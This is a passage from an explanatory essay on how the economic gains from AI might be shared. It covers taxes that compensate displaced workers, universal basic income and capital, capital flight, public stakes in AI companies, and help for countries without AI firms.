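OpenAI's history partly tests whether such plans can be relied on. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its controlling nonprofit. In October 2025 it removed the cap and instead gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26%. Defenders can say that the nonprofit exchanged an uncertain claim for shares then worth about $130 billion. Critics can reply that the original promise would have been worth more in the extreme cases it was made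 for. The episode shows that a company under pressure from investors may renegotiate such a promise well before any windfall arrives.

### When taxes can compensate the losers

A government can compensate people who lose from AI only if it can raise enough money when they need it. Jackson and Kanik study when this is possible. To simplify their tax analysis, they consider two groups of workers: those AI can replace and those who help build it, such as engineers. They assume that everyone keeps working whatever the tax rate, and that workers AI displaces from one task find another at a lower wage.

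In a competitive market, AI raises total output, so the builders always gain more than the replaceable workers lose. A tax on the builders can therefore make both groups better off than before. The tax rate depends on the government's aim. The table applies the model to a case where the two groups are equally large and equally important in ordinary production, and only the builders produce AI. Both wages start at 100, and AI productivity starts at the level where firms first adopt it.

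| AI productivity | Wage of a replaceable worker | Wage of an AI builder | Tax on builders that restores the lost wage | Tax on builders that makes incomes equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 25% | 38% |
| 9 | 33 | 300 | 22% | 44% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 9% | 50% |

If a government only wants to protect replaceable workers from loss, it needs a tax that rises at first and later falls, because the builders become so rich that a small part of their income is enough. The tax has to keep rising if the government wants both groups to share the growth. The first policy is a Pareto improvement, but it gives replaceable workers none of the gains.

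Jackson and Kanik find that if one company controls AI, taxing its profits would not at first raise enough to cover workers' losses. A monopolist begins by selling little AI at a small profit, while wages start to fall immediately. With the same numbers as in the table, profits would cover only about three-quarters of the losses when AI is four times as productive as when firms first adopted it, and all of them at about 5.9 times. Until then, the government also has to tax the people whose incomes are rising.

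After redistribution, workers do better under competition than under a monopoly, because a monopolist holds back production and leaves less to share. A government could cap the monopolist's price to get the same result. Jackson and Kanik add that the government need not tax only engineers. If AI builders also need scarce chips, energy or land, the owners of those resources will gain too, and the government can tax them as well.

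These results show that compensation is affordable, but not that anyone will pay it. They also depend heavily on the assumption that highly paid engineers neither work less nor emigrate. The tax base consists mainly of wages, so the model offers little evidence about a time when AI builds itself.

### What would still work after full automation

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares policies as AI takes over more tasks. In their model, production needs both physical capital, including chips and robots, and instructions from people or AI. Each is of little use without the other. The economy moves through three stages: AI is first a tool, then does some essential tasks alone, and finally does all of them.

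In the first two stages, people are still the scarce input, so labour keeps a stable share of income in the long run. In the third stage, AI software can spread to every available machine, and machines become the scarce input. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of chips, robots and other physical capital. Software earns a large share for a time, but that share eventually shrinks towards zero.

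This affects a token tax, which is a charge on the use of AI models. The tax could at first reduce inequality more than a general tax on capital, because ownership of AI is even more concentrated than ownership of other capital, but later it would raise almost no revenue. The table gives the long-run effects that Growiec and colleagues find and the main weakness of each policy.

| Policy | Inequality of income | Inequality of ownership | Main weakness |
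|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone receives a stake in capital | Falls | Falls | People may sell their stakes |
| Tax on capital, paid out equally | Falls | Unchanged | Capital can move abroad |
| Permits to build chips and robots, with the revenue paid out equally | Falls | Unchanged | Governments must monitor factories closely |
| Tax on consumption, paid out equally | Falls somewhat | Unchanged | AI may use resources that no person consumes |
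| Tax on land or energy, paid out equally | Falls somewhat | Unchanged | It may raise little for a long time |
| Tax on AI use, paid out equally | Unchanged | Unchanged | The income it taxes shrinks |

An equal cash payment to everyone is usually called a universal basic income. No country has adopted one permanently. Experiments have generally found that recipients work only slightly less. Growiec and colleagues stress that the payment must grow with the income from capital. A fixed $10,000 is a tenth of an average income of $100,000 but only a thousandth of an average income of $10 million. They expect capital owners to lobby for slower increases in the payment.

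Some people prefer universal basic capital, in which each person receives a stake that pays an income and that nobody can sell or accumulate. If the public's holdings grow as fast as everyone else's, the stake grows with the economy and politicians don't have to keep raising it. Suppose all capital returns 20% a year, and a public fund that owns 10% of it pays out its entire return, while private owners spend half of theirs and reinvest the rest. After 25 years, the fund's payments are the same size, but private capital has grown about elevenfold, so the fund's share has fallen to about 1%.

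Growiec and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that inequality within each kind of property stays constant unless a policy changes it. Trammell and Patel expect this inequality to grow, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. If they are right, a single distribution of shares won't be enough, and the public fund will need to reinvest much of its income or receive new shares regularly. Growiec and colleagues' model also assumes that AI stays under human control. It is a good guide to which policies would stop working, but it doesn't estimate how large a tax or stake would have to be, so it is a poor guide to how much money the policies would raise.

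### Taxing capital that can leave

Some heads of AI companies say they should pay more tax. Jackson and Kanik quote a 2026 OpenAI policy paper that suggests relying more on taxes on capital gains, corporate income and lasting profits from AI. They also quote Dario Amodei, who said in 2025 that the answer would involve "taxes on people like me". In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that billionaires should support a well-designed tax because otherwise they would get a badly designed one. These statements make a tax easier to pass, but they are not binding and don't specify a rate.

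Trammell and Patel argue that if machines do all the work, a global tax on capital that rises steeply with wealth will be almost the only way to prevent extreme inequality. They think redistribution would be easier to justify than it is now, since governments would no longer need to reward people for hard work. They favour heavy taxes on large inheritances in particular, because people seem to care less about money they leave behind than about money they spend themselves.

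They accept that the tax would slow growth, and by more than a similar tax does today. If capital earns 20% a year and its owners reinvest everything, the economy grows 38-fold in 20 years. If the government takes half of the return and people spend it, growth falls to 10% a year and the economy grows less than sevenfold. Many people might still prefer a fair share of the smaller total. A government could reinvest part of the tax in a public fund, which would preserve some of the growth but leave less to pay out now.

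The larger problem is that owners can invest elsewhere. If an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raises its tax, she can leave her existing machines where they are and send all new investment to the other. If her capital earns 5% a year, she would have twice as much in the low-tax country after about eight years. At 100% a year, this would take about seven months.

Full automation would also make it less important which country a business operates in. Today a factory has to be near people with the right skills, but a robot factory could operate almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or space. A tax haven might attract so much capital that it became too powerful for other countries to punish. Trammell and Patel hope that AI could help governments monitor one another and keep agreements, but they call this hope tenuous.

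Recent experience supports their caution. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinational companies. In January 2026, after pressure from the United States, they agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from its main provisions. If governments can't hold companies from the country with the largest AI companies to a 15% tax, a much higher tax on wealth seems unlikely.

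Governments have some options that don't require every country to agree. One is to tax natural resources such as land, which cannot move, but this could raise little while those resources earn only about 5% of income. Customers don't move easily either, and one proposal that Growiec and colleagues survey would make large companies contribute shares to a public fund in proportion to their domestic sales. A company that moved its data centres to a tax haven would still owe the contribution as long as it sold to people in the country.

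Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a 50% public stake in AI companies would go much further than any of the companies' own pledges. Shares give their holder a claim on profits earned anywhere in the world, so a company couldn't shrink the public's part by moving its profits abroad. If the shares carried votes, the public would also have real influence over the company.

Opponents can object that investors would put less money into American AI if they expected to lose half of their stake, and that new companies would start in other countries. A compulsory transfer would probably face a court challenge, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. A government that owned half of the AI industry would also have a conflict of interest, because it would profit from regulating the industry loosely. Like oil states, it would depend less on its citizens' taxes.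 Supporters can answer that private owners have an even stronger interest in weak rules, and that voters can at least remove a government. The argument for a public stake is therefore strongest where elections and courts work well and an independent body manages the shares.

### Countries without AI companies

Most of these plans would share the gains within only one country. Musk promised shares to American children, and Sanders's bill concerns an American public stake. A tax on profits or capital goes mainly to the country where the company or its owners are. People elsewhere may get cheaper goods and services, but that helps them less if they lose their wages.

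In the model of Growiec and colleagues, a country without AI companies has less income to redistribute because the income from foreign-owned machines and software goes abroad. The country can still become more equal, since fewer of its own people are rich. It makes no difference to residents whether foreigners or independent AI systems collect the money.

Such a country can tax what foreign companies sell to its residents. If its people and businesses spend $10 billion a year on foreign AI, a 10% tax raises up to $1 billion, even if the seller has no office there. The country's own customers would pay part of that through higher prices, and the seller's government might retaliate with tariffs. A small country also has little bargaining power if only one company sells what it needs, so competition among AI suppliers matters as much for its tax revenue as for its prices.

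A country could also buy shares in foreign AI companies through a national fund. Norway's fund already owns parts of thousands of foreign companies, and its claim on their profits is legally as strong as any other shareholder's. But the countries that most need such a fund have the least money to start one, and a foreign government could freeze their shares in a dispute.

Otherwise they depend on generosity. Wealthy countries gave about $212 billion in official aid in 2024, or 0.33% of their national income, less than half of the 0.7% target that the United Nations adopted in 1970. If their income rose tenfold and they gave the same fraction, aid would reach about $2.1 trillion a year. But aid is easy to cancel, as the United States showed when it closed its main aid agency in 2025, and the people who lose it can't vote in the donor's elections.

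Gifts do go much further among the very poor. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. If they alone received the $50 billion stake, each would get about $62, or at least three weeks' income. Anthropic's fund could legally do something like this, because its terms do not limit it to Americans. The Windfall Clause could do it on a far larger scale. A company could name the foreign recipients in the contract while it still has competitors and a government can still enforce the contract.
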